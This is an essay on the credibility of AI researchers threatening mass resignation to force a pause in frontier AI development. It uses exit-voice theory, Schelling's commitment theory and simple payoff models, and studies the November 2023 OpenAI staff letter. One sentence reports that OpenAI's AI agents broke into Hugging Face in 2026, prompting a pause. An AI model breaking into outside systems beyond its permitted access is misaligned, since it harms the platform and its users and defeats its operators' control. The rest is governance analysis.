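# The Credibility of Mass-Resignation Threats by AI Researchers

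## Exit, voice and the threat to quit

A mass-resignation threat is a joint warning by employees that they will quit unless their employer meets a demand. AI researchers could demand that their company slow down. Some of the people who build the most capable AI systems fear that these systems will become dangerous before anyone learns to control them. Quitting together is one of the few ways they can put pressure on their company without waiting for a government to act.

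Suppose two hundred researchers at an AI company sign a letter to its chief executive. They want the company to stop training its next model until outsiders have tested the current one, and they say they will resign at the end of the month if it refuses. A rival company learns of the letter and offers all two hundred jobs, computing power and the same pay. The offer makes the threat more credible, because none of the researchers risks going without a salary. But it also lets the chief executive reasonably reply that they would build the same model at the rival a few months later, so resigning would do little to slow development.

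The company in this example is a frontier lab, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. A pause is a deliberate halt or slowdown in training or releasing more capable models, by one lab or by several. That covers a lot of ground. A three-month delay to one release is a pause, and so is an agreement among all the leading labs to stop large training runs, and staff who could win the delay may have no hope at all of winning the agreement. Nor does a pause have to stop all research. It would normally halt capabilities research, which is work that makes AI models more powerful, and leave room for safety research, which aims to make them controllable and harmless. (The line is blurry. A method that gets a model to follow instructions more reliably makes it safer, and also easier to sell.)

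Researchers may have power over a frontier lab because they know how to run a very large training run, including which tricks work and which ones failed last year. Much of this knowledge is unwritten, which makes it harder to buy than chips. If enough of them leave at once, the lab loses time while others learn. Investors, customers and officials may also take a mass departure as a sign that something is wrong, since staff see things that outsiders do not. Researchers also have power over whether a pause holds, because they would have to do the work it rules out and would be among the first to notice if a manager quietly restarted that work. All of this depends on how hard they are to replace with new people or AI systems.

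### Leaving and complaining

The usual terms for the researchers' choice come from the economist Albert O. Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Hirschman asked what people do when a firm, a public service or a state gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or try to change the organization from within by complaint, petition or pressure, which he called voice. Economists knew a great deal about exit, such as customers switching brands, but had little to say about voice. Hirschman later described much of the book as an attempt to persuade them that voice could complement exit, and occasionally replace it, in pushing a failing organization to recover.

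Managers can learn more from voice than from exit, because they find out from a complaint why someone is unhappy, and from a resignation only that the person was. If thirty researchers leave separately over a year, the chief executive can put it down to pay or burnout. A joint threat to quit combines voice with the prospect of exit, and the reasons behind it are much harder to misread.

Hirschman starts from the point that the possibility of exit gives voice its force. Managers can more easily ignore a complaint from someone with nowhere else to go than one from someone with three job offers, even if the person with the offers never accepts one.

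Being able to leave can make a complaint effective, but when leaving is very easy, people are less inclined to complain. Complaining takes time, makes enemies and may achieve nothing, while leaving is quick and certain. Hirschman thought that some rulers understood this. Latin American governments had long encouraged their opponents to go into exile, and he suggested that the region's generous right of asylum could almost pass for a "conspiracy in restraint of voice". A lab's managers might similarly not mind if a rival hired their troublesome critics.

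Who leaves first also matters. Hirschman's example is a publicly funded school whose teaching gets worse. The parents who care most about quality, and who can pay, move their children to private schools. The school loses the people most likely to notice problems and press for a remedy, and because it runs on public money, their departure puts little financial pressure on it. Hirschman concluded, unusually for an economist, that a tight monopoly might be preferable in cases like this, because the most demanding customers would stay and complain.

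Early resignations are probably the least comfortable part of the theory for anyone who wants to organize a joint threat at a lab. The researchers most worried about safety are the most likely to resign early, one at a time, and each departure slightly lowers the average level of worry among the remaining staff. By the time somebody drafts a joint letter, many of the people most likely to sign it may have left.

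Loyalty is Hirschman's term for the attachment that makes a dissatisfied member stay longer and try voice before exit. It tends to be stronger when the organization was hard to get into. Loyalty keeps some of the people who care most inside long enough to do some good. It can also make their threats to quit hard to believe, since a manager who knows how attached the researchers are to their colleagues and project may doubt that they would leave.

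The theory fits employees less neatly than it fits customers, because a manager, unlike a shop, has authority over the people who complain. The manager may treat a complaint as disloyalty, in which case loyal employees learn to keep quiet. Critics have also pointed out that Hirschman paid little attention to collective action, meaning how people manage to act at the same time when each would prefer someone else to take the risk. That problem is a large part of what makes a joint threat difficult.

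Hirschman later qualified part of his argument. He had treated more exit as meaning less voice, and vice versa. But in 1989 a growing wave of departures from East Germany drove many of those who wanted to stay to protest for change, and in a 1993 article he acknowledged that exit and voice had worked together there. A few well-publicized resignations from a lab could similarly prompt the remaining staff to speak up, though it is hard to say in advance whether resignations will have that effect or simply leave the lab with fewer critics.

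Hirschman placed the boycott on the border between exit and voice because boycotters leave but promise to come back if the organization changes. He thought the tactic suited customers who had no other supplier at hand and could do without the product for a while, so a boycott, like a strike, hurts both sides. The promise to return gives the firm a reason to act, since it gains nothing by pleasing a customer who has gone for good. Researchers could similarly quit and promise to return on the day the company announces the pause. This promise would be more convincing from people living on their savings than from people who had just signed with a rival, who might not want to leave their new colleagues and shares six months later.

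### When leaving is no escape

Hirschman saw that people can resign from some organizations but cannot escape what they produce. These organizations produce public goods, such as national defence, or public evils, such as a disastrous war, which reach everyone in a community whether or not they pay or belong. Even a parent who solves the problem for one child by moving that child to a better school still has to live among the pupils whom the bad school taught.

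Full exit is therefore impossible in these cases, and leaving means resigning in protest and fighting the organization from outside. A member who will still suffer from the organization's output after leaving has to consider whether leaving will make that output better or worse, whereas a customer who switches brands can forget about the old one.

A researcher who fears AI is in this position. If the lab's next model could do catastrophic harm, resigning protects neither the researcher nor anyone else unless it changes what gets built or how carefully. Resigning might make the harm less likely by slowing the work, or more likely if the replacement is less cautious. Some people would resign regardless because they do not want to have contributed to the harm, which is a coherent reason to leave but a different one from wanting to bring about a pause.

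Writing during the Vietnam War, Hirschman was struck by how few of the senior American officials who doubted it resigned in protest. Part of his explanation was that people inside an organization that is producing a public evil come to believe that things would be worse without them. This belief gets stronger as the policy deteriorates, so leaving becomes harder just when one would expect it to become easier. He did not regard this as mere cowardice, since a government can do enormous damage and it is useful to have some doubters inside it when a crisis arrives, provided that they speak up. But he suspected that too many people stayed too long. He also observed that colleagues came to see the doubters who stayed as the official dissenters, and discounted their objections because they were predictable.

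A worried AI researcher can easily reason the same way, that if this technology is so dangerous, careful people should be the ones building it. That may well be true, but bad news about the lab can never weaken the argument, because every new reason for alarm is also a new reason to stay. One defence would be for researchers to write down in advance what would make them leave.

Managers can follow this logic too. If the two hundred signatories argue that the next model could be catastrophic, and many of them have said for years that they work at the lab because someone responsible has to, then a more alarming letter strengthens their own case for staying.

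### Why a costly threat needs backing

A threat is credible if its target expects the threatener to carry it out when the demand is refused. The economist Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains why that expectation can be so hard to create. Some threats only tell the other side what one would do anyway. A shopkeeper who warns a competitor that he will match any price cut is describing his own incentives, so the competitor has little reason to doubt him. Other threats are to do something that would also hurt the threatener. Schelling's examples include a union that threatens a costly strike unless the employer adds a few cents to the wage. The union doesn't want to strike beforehand, and it still doesn't once the employer has refused, because the threat has already failed and the members would be giving up their pay for nothing. The employer can work this out too.

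The union makes a threat by announcing what it will do if refused. To be believed, it also has to ensure that it would follow through, by removing or penalizing its option to back down. Schelling called this a commitment, a voluntary and irreversible sacrifice of the freedom to back down, made where the other side can see it.

His wage example shows how ordinary this can be. A union means to insist on $2 and expects management to counter with $1.60. Before the talks, its officials tell the members that the company can afford $2, and perhaps even that any negotiator who gets much less must be incompetent. The negotiators then could not accept $1.60 even if they wanted to, because they have lost control of the members or would lose their own positions. They have strengthened their bargaining position by deliberately reducing their own authority, because management now faces a strike that the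 union's leaders cannot call off.

Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, treats a commitment as a penalty that people impose on themselves for backing down, and shows that it works only if the penalty is larger than what they would gain by backing down. To use invented numbers, if resigning would cost a researcher $300,000 in forfeited shares and upheaval, and staying after a public vow to leave would cause her embarrassment equivalent to $100,000, management should expect her to stay. If the embarrassment were equivalent to $400,000, management should expect her to leave. The rival's offer lowers the cost of resigning instead. If it makes up for the lost shares, resigning costs her almost nothing, and she hardly needs a commitment because, like the shopkeeper, she is telling the lab what she would do anyway.

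Schelling also argued that a threat can work even if carrying it out would hurt the person making it more than it would hurt the target. Researchers could lose more from a walkout than their lab would and still get their way, as long as managers believed the walkout would happen and would rather pause than face one.

Two hundred researchers could most obviously commit themselves to resigning by staking their reputations on it, which Schelling pointed out requires publicity. Outsiders have to know both what the researchers demanded and what happened afterwards, so a private letter binds its signatories much less than a published one. The demand also has to be exact. If the signatories demand that the lab pause "until it is safe", both sides will want to avoid the resignations once the deadline passes, and may accept a new safety committee as an excuse. If management can see that loophole in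 advance, the threat is weaker from the start. A demand for no training run above a stated size before a stated date leaves less room for such excuses.

Schelling also suggested breaking a large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few makes the rest believable. For example, one team could resign each week. With researchers, though, this has the same problem as Hirschman's school example, because the people who volunteer for the first week are likely to be the most determined. Management may reasonably guess that the later teams will be less so.

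A threat may also need a promise to go with it. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling describes a game in which one player's threat fails without a promise, because the other player would do worse by giving in than by defying it. The lab is in that position if it expects its researchers to leave whatever it does, since by pausing it would lose time as well as staff. The researchers therefore have to convince the lab that they will stay if it pauses. The rival's offer makes this harder, because a chief executive who suspects that half the signatories want the other job anyway has little reason to concede.

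Schelling's later book *Arms and Influence* sorts threats roughly by how hard they are to make credible. Some are persuasive in themselves, some take work, and some are bound to look like bluffs. A threat to quit could belong in any of these groups, depending on who makes it. Researchers with equivalent offers in hand can easily make the threat credible, but those who have told everyone that only their presence keeps the lab careful will look as if they are bluffing.

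### Forcing, protecting and preventing a pause

So far the researchers have been trying to force a lab that is still racing to develop AI to pause. The same threat can also protect a pause that a lab has already promised, and people who want to keep building can use it to prevent or end a pause.

Strategists distinguish between threats that compel someone to act and threats that deter someone from acting. According to *Credible Commitments*, the two differ in timing, initiative and monitoring. Deterrence can be passive. During the Cold War, the United States could declare that it would answer an attack on Western Europe with everything it had, including nuclear weapons, and then wait indefinitely, having to act only if the Soviet army attacked.

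Forcing a pause is compulsion, and the people making the threat have to do more. They need a deadline, because without one managers can agree in principle and carry on training. They have to disrupt their own working lives to begin the confrontation, and someone has to check afterwards that the lab has stopped. Managers have to give up something they are already doing, in view of competitors and investors.

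Threatening to resign to protect a pause is closer to deterrence. Suppose a lab has published a rule that it will stop training if a model shows certain dangerous abilities in testing, and its researchers declare that they will resign if the lab breaks the rule. The researchers can then keep working as normal, perhaps for years. Managers who comply lose only what they have already promised to give up, and asking the lab to keep its word is easier to defend in public than demanding that it change course.

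The threat is vulnerable to what strategists call salami tactics, a series of steps each too small to set off the threatened response. Managers might adjust the test, then reinterpret a borderline result, then approve a training run as a limited experiment. Two hundred people might not give up their jobs over any one of these steps. Schelling recommended tying the response to each increment rather than to a single critical point. Researchers might object publicly to the first change to the rule, have a few people resign at the next, and reserve the mass walkout for an open breach.

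Researchers who oppose a pause can threaten to leave a lab that adopts one or keeps one going for too long. Their position is simpler than that of researchers who want a pause, because they can keep building whether or not their lab gives in. Researchers who want a pause may end up doing the work they wanted to stop if their lab refuses and they take a rival's offer. In November 2023, almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board that had dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, stepped down. That dispute was over who should run the company rather than over a pause, but the staff could also have carried on with their work elsewhere if the board refused.

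## How to test a threat to quit

Anyone judging a threat to quit has to estimate whether the staff would leave, whether the lab would rather give in than lose them, and whether their leaving would slow AI development. Each estimate has a short formula. The formulas are too crude to predict much, but they make it easier to see which number two people disagree about. The figures in the worked examples are invented.

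### Would they leave, and would the lab give in?

A researcher leaves if

**A + M > K**

A, M and K are all in dollars. A is the value of her outside option, the best job or other life open to her if she leaves. M is the value she puts on acting on principle, measured as the most she would pay to avoid taking part in something she thinks is wrong. K is the value of keeping her job, including her unvested shares, which the company has promised her but which she loses if she leaves before a set date.

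Suppose K is $5 million over two years, most of it in unvested shares. Her best alternative is a university post worth $1 million, and M is $2 million. Leaving is worth $3 million, so she stays. If a rival then offers her a package worth $4.5 million, leaving is worth $6.5 million, so she quits even though the rival would pay her less than her lab does.

M depends on what the lab has done. *What if AI safety employees unionised*, a LessWrong post, points out that nobody will give up millions in unvested shares over a minor lapse, so a threat to quit over one is not believable. K can change too. If a hundred colleagues resign, the shares may fall, which makes staying less attractive to everyone else. A pause could also lower the value of the shares. *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* proposes that a lab should tell recruits that it plans to pause one day and that their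 equity might then "tank". Demanding a pause may therefore cost researchers money, which makes the demand look sincere but probably also makes fewer of them willing to sign it.

The lab gives in if

**p × L > C**

Let p be the probability managers assign to the staff leaving if the lab refuses their demand, L the lab's loss if they leave, and C the cost of yielding. Suppose L is $40 billion and C is $30 billion. If p is 0.5, managers expect to lose $20 billion by refusing, which is less than the cost of yielding, so they refuse. If p is 0.9, they expect to lose $36 billion by refusing, so they yield. The tipping point is C divided by L, which is 0.75 here. If L were smaller than C, managers would refuse even if they were certain that all the staff would leave.

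Since p is the managers' belief, even completely sincere researchers can fail if the managers doubt them. Managers also have to allow for losing the staff even after a pause. If they put the chance of that at b, pausing saves them only (p − b) × L. With p at 0.9 and b at 0.2, that is $28 billion, which is not enough to make them pause. Researchers who threaten to leave may therefore also need to promise to stay if the managers agree to pause.

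### The exit and voice game

Political scientists have reached nearly the same two conditions by modeling Hirschman's theory as a game. In *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, Clark, Golder and Golder (2017) use a citizen and a government as the players, but a researcher and a lab's managers can fill the same roles.

Before the game starts, the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen. She moves first and can leave for a payoff of E, put up with the loss for a payoff of 0, or complain, which lowers her payoff by c. If she complains, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she chooses again between leaving and staying. The government gets an extra L whenever she stays.

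The solution starts from the end of the game. A citizen whose complaint has failed will leave only if E is greater than 0, which is the first test, with E standing for A + M − K. A government that knows she would leave gets L if it gives in and keeps her, and 1 if it ignores her and loses her. It therefore gives in only if L is greater than 1, which is the second test with p and C both set to 1. So a researcher has power over a lab only if she has somewhere better to go and the lab can't easily do without her.

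Often the government does not know whether she would leave. Clark and colleagues show that people with and without good alternatives may then both complain, and that the government gives in if it thinks departure is likely enough. The threshold follows from their payoffs. If p is the probability that she leaves when ignored, giving in is worth L and ignoring her is worth 1 + (1 − p)L on average. Giving in is therefore better when pL is greater than 1, which is the second test again. The government's doubt can give power to people who would otherwise have none, so Clark and colleagues advise anyone without a credible exit not to reveal that they lack one.

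Leaving can also be too attractive. If E is greater than 1 − c, the citizen leaves without complaining, even though the government would have given in. Suppose c, the burden of complaining, is 0.2. A successful complaint is then worth 0.8, so someone with an outside offer worth 0.9 will take the offer. A rival's offer therefore gives researchers bargaining power only while it is worth no more to them than a successful complaint.

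Gehlbach (2006), in *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice*, found a related problem at an earlier stage, when people decide whether to organize. In his model, members who organize bargain with their leaders, and the two sides equally split the gains from avoiding a walkout. Members who don't organize get an offer just good enough to keep them. Suppose there is 1 to divide, and each side would get 0.2 if the members left. Organized members get 0.5 and unorganized members get 0.2, so organizing is worth 0.3. If members could instead get 0.6 by leaving, organized members would get 0.7 and unorganized members 0.6. Members do better either way, but organizing is now worth only 0.1, and they won't do it if the effort outweighs that gain. Generous job offers could therefore strengthen an existing group of researchers while making a new group less likely to form.

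Workers also have less incentive to organize when their employer would lose little from a walkout. Gehlbach mentions Russian workers in the 1990s, who often quietly accepted long delays in their wages. This seems to be partly because many of their employers dominated the local job market and had little to fear from people leaving. A lab that could hand its researchers' work to AI systems would similarly have little to fear from resignations.

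Open threats to quit are a poor sample for judging how much power staff have, because they tend to come from cases in which one side has misjudged the other. Clark and colleagues add an opening move to the game, in which the government decides whether to take anything from the citizen. If it depends on her and knows that she could leave, it takes nothing and she never has to complain. Similarly, the most powerful staff may never need to write a letter, because their managers drop unpopular plans before announcing them.

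### Would AI development slow?

In both models, people who leave escape the harm they were complaining about. A researcher who fears AI does not, so she also needs to know what her resignation would do to the field as a whole. If n researchers leave, the field loses

**n × (1 − r − s × q)**

measured in units of one researcher's previous output. The share of the lost output that the lab replaces with people or AI systems new to frontier work is r. People hired from another frontier lab do not count towards r, because they leave a gap behind them. The share of leavers who resume capabilities research elsewhere is s, and q is their productivity there relative to before. The table shows three cases in which 100 researchers leave and r is 0.3.

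| Where the leavers go | s | q | Output the field loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few resume capabilities research | 0.1 | 0.8 | 62 |
| Over half resume it | 0.6 | 0.8 | 22 |
| Nearly all resume it and settle in quickly | 0.9 | 0.9 | −11 |

The minus sign in the last row means the walkout speeds up the field. Ninety leavers working at 90 percent of their old productivity do the work of 81 people, and the replacements do the work of another 30. The total rises from 100 to 111 because the resignations opened frontier jobs to newcomers while most of the leavers kept working. With r at 0.3, this happens whenever s times q is greater than 0.7. That doesn't require an extreme case, since q could be above 1 if the new employer provides more computing power.

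### The trouble with a rival's offer

A rival's offer makes the threat more believable, because it raises A and therefore p. It also raises L, since the lab would lose its researchers to a competitor. On the second test, both changes give managers more reason to give in. But the offer also raises s, so a walkout is less likely to slow the field and may speed it up.

This affects whether they would leave. The researcher with the $4.5 million offer was ready to go because she valued acting on principle at $2 million. If her principle is that AI development should slow down, doing the same work for a rival hardly serves it, so M may fall to zero. Leaving for the rival would then be worth $4.5 million, less than the $5 million she gets by staying. Leaving for the university would keep her principle intact but would be worth only $3 million in total, so she would stay.

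Her managers can work this out. They might have put p at 0.9 when they heard about the rival's offer, but if they know that many of the signatories think like her, they might lower it to 0.6. Their expected loss would then fall to $24 billion, and they would refuse. The same offer would make the threat more convincing if the signatories only wanted better pay, because they would be happy to carry it out.

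Some researchers already reason this way in public. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they thought no rival would act as responsibly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Staff who hold that view have a strong reason not to join a rival.

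The tension does not affect everyone. A researcher who simply refuses to work on her own lab's next model keeps the full value of M wherever her colleagues go. And if a threat works, nobody has to leave, so s does not matter. A group could therefore reasonably make a threat that it would regret carrying out, as long as it could persuade managers that it would follow through.

### Three ways round it

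The researchers could promise to leave frontier work altogether. If they all kept the promise, s would be zero, and in the example with 100 leavers the field would lose the output of 70 people. But they would be giving up the offer that made the threat believable. If the university post were her only alternative, the researcher in the example would leave only if she valued her principle at more than $4 million. The lab also loses less when no competitor gains its staff. This threat suits people who have already made their money, or who care a great deal. Well-paid jobs outside frontier research would help, because they raise A without raising s. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that non-profits could employ people who resign, particularly those whose visas depend on having a job, though a non-profit might struggle to hire dozens of expensive researchers at once.

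Researchers could also publicly commit themselves to quitting. Schelling imagined a house buyer who bets a third party $5,000 that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller then has to accept $16,000, unless he finds the third party and pays a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. Researchers could similarly each agree to forfeit $500,000 if the lab refuses their demands and they stay. But for two hundred people that comes to $100 million, which a lab with $40 billion at stake could easily cover with retention bonuses. It would be harder for the lab to make up for the damage to researchers' reputations if they publicly promised to quit and then stayed.

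*Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (Dutta, 2023) models Schelling's idea that people can commit themselves because conceding would hurt them. In that model, their ability to commit depends on what they demand, so researchers should choose the demand and the penalty for backing down together. A vow to resign raises p but does not change s. If two hundred people keep their word and then all join the rival, they may have sped up the work, so the vow also has to cover what they do after they resign.

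Striking instead of quitting avoids that problem, at least at first. In a research strike, staff keep their jobs but withhold work that would advance the lab's models. *Could frontier AI researchers collectively slow the race*, a proposal from May 2026, counts turning up and working only on safety as one way to "walk away" from capabilities work. While the strike lasts, s is zero, and the strikers can return to work the day the lab agrees, which makes their promise to stay much easier to believe. They can also keep bargaining, whereas someone who has resigned has usually lost her influence over her former employer. But the lab may dismiss them or, in the United States, hire permanent replacements for many kinds of striker. They would then be looking for work and could still take the rival's offer.

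### Why pausing alone costs so much

For a pause, most of C comes from rivals, because a lab that stops while they keep going loses customers and investors, and perhaps its place at the frontier. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition urging the US government to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories cited "intense competitive pressure" as the reason no lab could slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by pressing ahead whatever the others do, but all would do better if they all held back.

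$30 billion is modest compared with the sums involved. Nolan reported in September 2026 that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. A 2 percent fall from $2 trillion would be $40 billion. Competition can also keep labs going when they expect the result to be bad for them. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety as they develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work. Once the market passes a critical size, the firms in the model race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

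Managers can raise C themselves. Schelling noted that the best defence against a threat is to do what it would forbid before anyone makes it, or else to commit to doing so. A lab that expects trouble could start its training run early, or promise investors a release date that would be embarrassing to miss. Researchers who wait until the last moment to make their threat may find that managers have already done both.

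A smaller demand lowers C. If a three-month delay cost the lab $5 billion, managers facing a $40 billion loss should yield if they think the chance of a walkout is above one in eight, though they may also think a walkout over such a small demand is less likely. Labs can evidently withstand some short pauses. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) recounts that OpenAI paused parts of its frontier-model development in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the halt did not last, and on August 28, according to Nolan, the company began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

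If staff at all the frontier labs act together and demand that all of them pause, C, s and L all fall. C falls because no major rival pulls ahead. s falls because leavers have fewer places to resume the same work, though newcomers and labs outside the agreement could still hire them. L falls because a lab that loses its researchers is hurt less if its competitors have lost theirs too. Suppose L drops from $40 billion to $20 billion and C drops from $30 billion to $8 billion. Managers then yield once p passes 0.4 instead of 0.75. If C had fallen only to $15 billion, the threshold would have stayed at 0.75.

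Joint action also makes leaving harder on each person, because the rivals who might have hired her have little work to give her. But it can restore M, because resigning together has a real chance of slowing the field. A commenter on *Safety researchers should take public stance*, who works on capabilities at Anthropic, would probably quit if large fractions of the staff at other labs felt the same way, but does not believe that they do. A conditional pledge, which binds only once enough others have signed, is meant for people in this position.

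Only a minority of staff at three AI labs have signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a petition to the government, even though signing is a much smaller sacrifice than resigning. On July 28, 2026, the signatories made up 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's, according to a count quoted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026). These percentages probably understate the signatories' importance, because they included many of the best-known researchers.

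Some managers might quietly welcome a joint threat. According to Axios, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that no lab had solved alignment (making AI systems behave as intended) and monitoring (checking that they do) well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. A manager who believes that but can't stop alone without falling behind has less reason to fight a demand that applies equally to every competitor.

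### What the formulas leave out

The third test treats all researchers as equally important. In practice, five people who can rescue a failing training run may matter more than fifty others, and a lab may be able to keep those five with a private offer. Instead of yielding or refusing outright, managers can pay people to stay, grant half of the demand or wait for the group to split. They may also worry that giving in once will invite more demands, a risk that belongs in C but is very hard to estimate.

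The effect of a walkout also changes over time. A lab might replace almost none of the lost output in the first month and most of it after a year, while the people who left spend those months finding jobs and learning a new employer's systems. The field could lose a lot of output for a few months and none after that. Whether the walkout has failed then depends on what the researchers wanted the time for. If a government used those months to pass a law, the walkout could matter far more than the amount of output lost. The formula also leaves out how careful the people doing the work are, so it would miss the harm if research moved from a cautious lab to a reckless one and continued at the same speed.

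Both published models assume that people can act together if it benefits them. In *Taking Voice Seriously*, Schoppa objects that this skips the hardest part of politics, and that people often organize precisely because they cannot leave. On this view, leaders respond when their members can leave easily or cannot leave at all, but are less likely to respond in between. In career terms, researchers with good job offers and many unvested shares are probably in between. But those who expect the next models to endanger everyone cannot escape that danger wherever they work, and this may do more to unite them than any job offer.

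## The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The threat by OpenAI's staff to leave for Microsoft is the clearest case of a mass-resignation threat at a frontier lab, and it worked. Nearly all of the staff signed the letter within a day. But people threatening to resign to demand a pause in AI development would lack most of the advantages that OpenAI's staff had.

Much of the evidence comes from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which he co-founded. Before and during the trial in spring 2026, lawyers questioned the main participants under oath and made many of their private messages public.

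### Five days in November

OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2023 the nonprofit's board still controlled the company. The directors were supposed to put the mission, ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, ahead of investors' profits. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports that on Thursday, November 16, four of them signed a document dismissing Altman and making the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the website Quora.

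The board told Altman at noon on Friday that he was fired and published a short statement saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no seat on the board. Murati warned its executives 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard the news, according to GeekWire, a technology news site that reviewed more than 200 documents from the lawsuit. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, lost his board seat the same day and quit within hours. Jakub Pachocki, then head of research, and a few other researchers also resigned. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wrote to colleagues that weekend that a "whole horde" of employees had told Altman and Brockman they would resign too.

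By Saturday evening Microsoft's lawyers had drawn up the papers for a new subsidiary that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. Sutskever testified in October 2025 that the directors spoke to Anthropic's leaders that weekend about a merger in which Anthropic would take over OpenAI's leadership (*Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*). He recalled that Toner was the most supportive director and that he himself was very unhappy about the idea. The talks ended almost immediately because Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

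On Sunday Murati told a director that she planned to bring Altman and Brockman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman to run a new AI research group, which their colleagues could join.

The letter went to the board on Monday. Its signatories wanted the board to appoint two new lead independent directors (they suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd), reinstate Altman and Brockman, and then resign in full. Otherwise, they might leave "imminently" for Microsoft's new subsidiary. They wrote that "Microsoft has assured us that there are positions for all OpenAI employees", according to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*.

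OODA Loop reported an early count of 505 signatures. The number soon passed 700, and by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt*. Murati's name was at the top of the letter, and Sutskever also signed.

Even then the remaining directors did not give in. A person with direct knowledge of the negotiations told the newspaper that the directors were prepared to test whether the staff would really quit. On Tuesday Scott publicly promised that Microsoft would match the pay of any OpenAI employee who joined. Late that night OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a new board of Taylor, the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo.

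The staff did not get everything they asked for. D'Angelo kept his seat, and Altman accepted an investigation into his dismissal. Microsoft may also have had more influence than the signatories over who joined the board. Nadella and his colleagues discussed 14 candidates and vetoed at least two, according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*, though Nadella described their input as suggestions.

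### Why the threat was so strong

The dismissal put the value of the staff's shares at risk. The investment firm Thrive Capital was arranging to buy shares from employees at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, in a sale due to end in early December. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits* reported that some investors were considering writing their holdings down to zero. Employees who stayed under the old board might therefore have been left with shares they could not sell, so on the first test they had much less to lose by leaving.

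OpenAI's staff also stood to gain if the board gave in, because Altman's return would revive the sale of employee shares, so they did not have to choose between their principles and their money. A demand for a pause reverses both incentives, because the shares are more likely to fall if the lab agrees than if it refuses.

Microsoft's guarantee covered everyone as a group, so nobody had to look for a job alone, and researchers could expect to keep the same colleagues, the same boss and much the same work. Other companies were also bidding for OpenAI's staff. Fortune (2023) reported that the head of Salesforce offered to match the pay of any OpenAI researcher who resigned and, in a separate post, extended the offer to employees whose US visas were at risk.

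Nadella confirmed under oath that Microsoft had estimated that hiring the whole team would cost roughly $25 billion. This averages about $32 million for each of the 770 employees, although the money would have been spread very unevenly. He testified that he had not wanted to hire them, but that the worst outcome would have been for them to join Microsoft's competitors. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI's work and was willing to pay to keep it going. Researchers who wanted the work to stop would probably struggle to find anyone willing to spend a comparable sum on them.

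The second test also favored the staff. Without its employees, OpenAI would have had computers and contracts but hardly anyone to use them. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Company that created ChatGPT is thrown into turmoil* quoted one signatory, the research scientist Noam Brown, as writing that there would be "no OpenAI left to govern" unless Altman and Brockman returned. Customers had started approaching the AI companies Anthropic and Cohere in case the crisis continued.

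Meeting the demand required the company to give up almost nothing. The board had to change the chief executive and its own membership, but it did not have to cancel a training run, delay a product or let a rival get ahead. Anyone could check the next morning whether it had made the changes. A pause would require a lab to give up far more and would be much harder to check.

The directors may have weighed the loss of staff differently, since their duty was to the mission and not to the company's value. When Altman asked Murati whether it was time to send them the letter, she texted back that it "wouldn't matter". In her account, the directors "don't care if everyone quits" and simply did not want Altman's "hand on agi". If she was right, the threat to quit would not have worried them much.

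But Microsoft's offer undermined that position too. If the board refused, Altman would probably carry on building AGI at Microsoft with many of the same people, and the nonprofit would have no authority over them. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, already thought on the Monday that removing Altman might shift rapid development out of OpenAI instead of slowing it. The directors could not get what they wanted by holding out, whether or not they cared about the company's survival.

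The third test matters a great deal for a pause, but it hardly mattered to staff who mostly wanted to keep building. Their work might have resumed quite quickly because Microsoft already had extensive rights to OpenAI's technology (Siegler, *Microsoft's Would-Have-Been $30B "Hackquisition" of OpenAI*). Observers disagreed about how a breakup would have affected the field. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya expected OpenAI's teams to scatter and create more competition, while Jason Schloetzer, who studies corporate governance at Georgetown, thought that splitting up the talent would slow innovation (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*).

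At the same time, investors were exploring legal action against the board, and some of OpenAI's executives were working against the directors. Hetzner credits Microsoft's job guarantee with forcing the board to give in. That seems right but incomplete, and it is not possible to say whether the letter or the investors' pressure would have succeeded without the other.

### Would they have gone?

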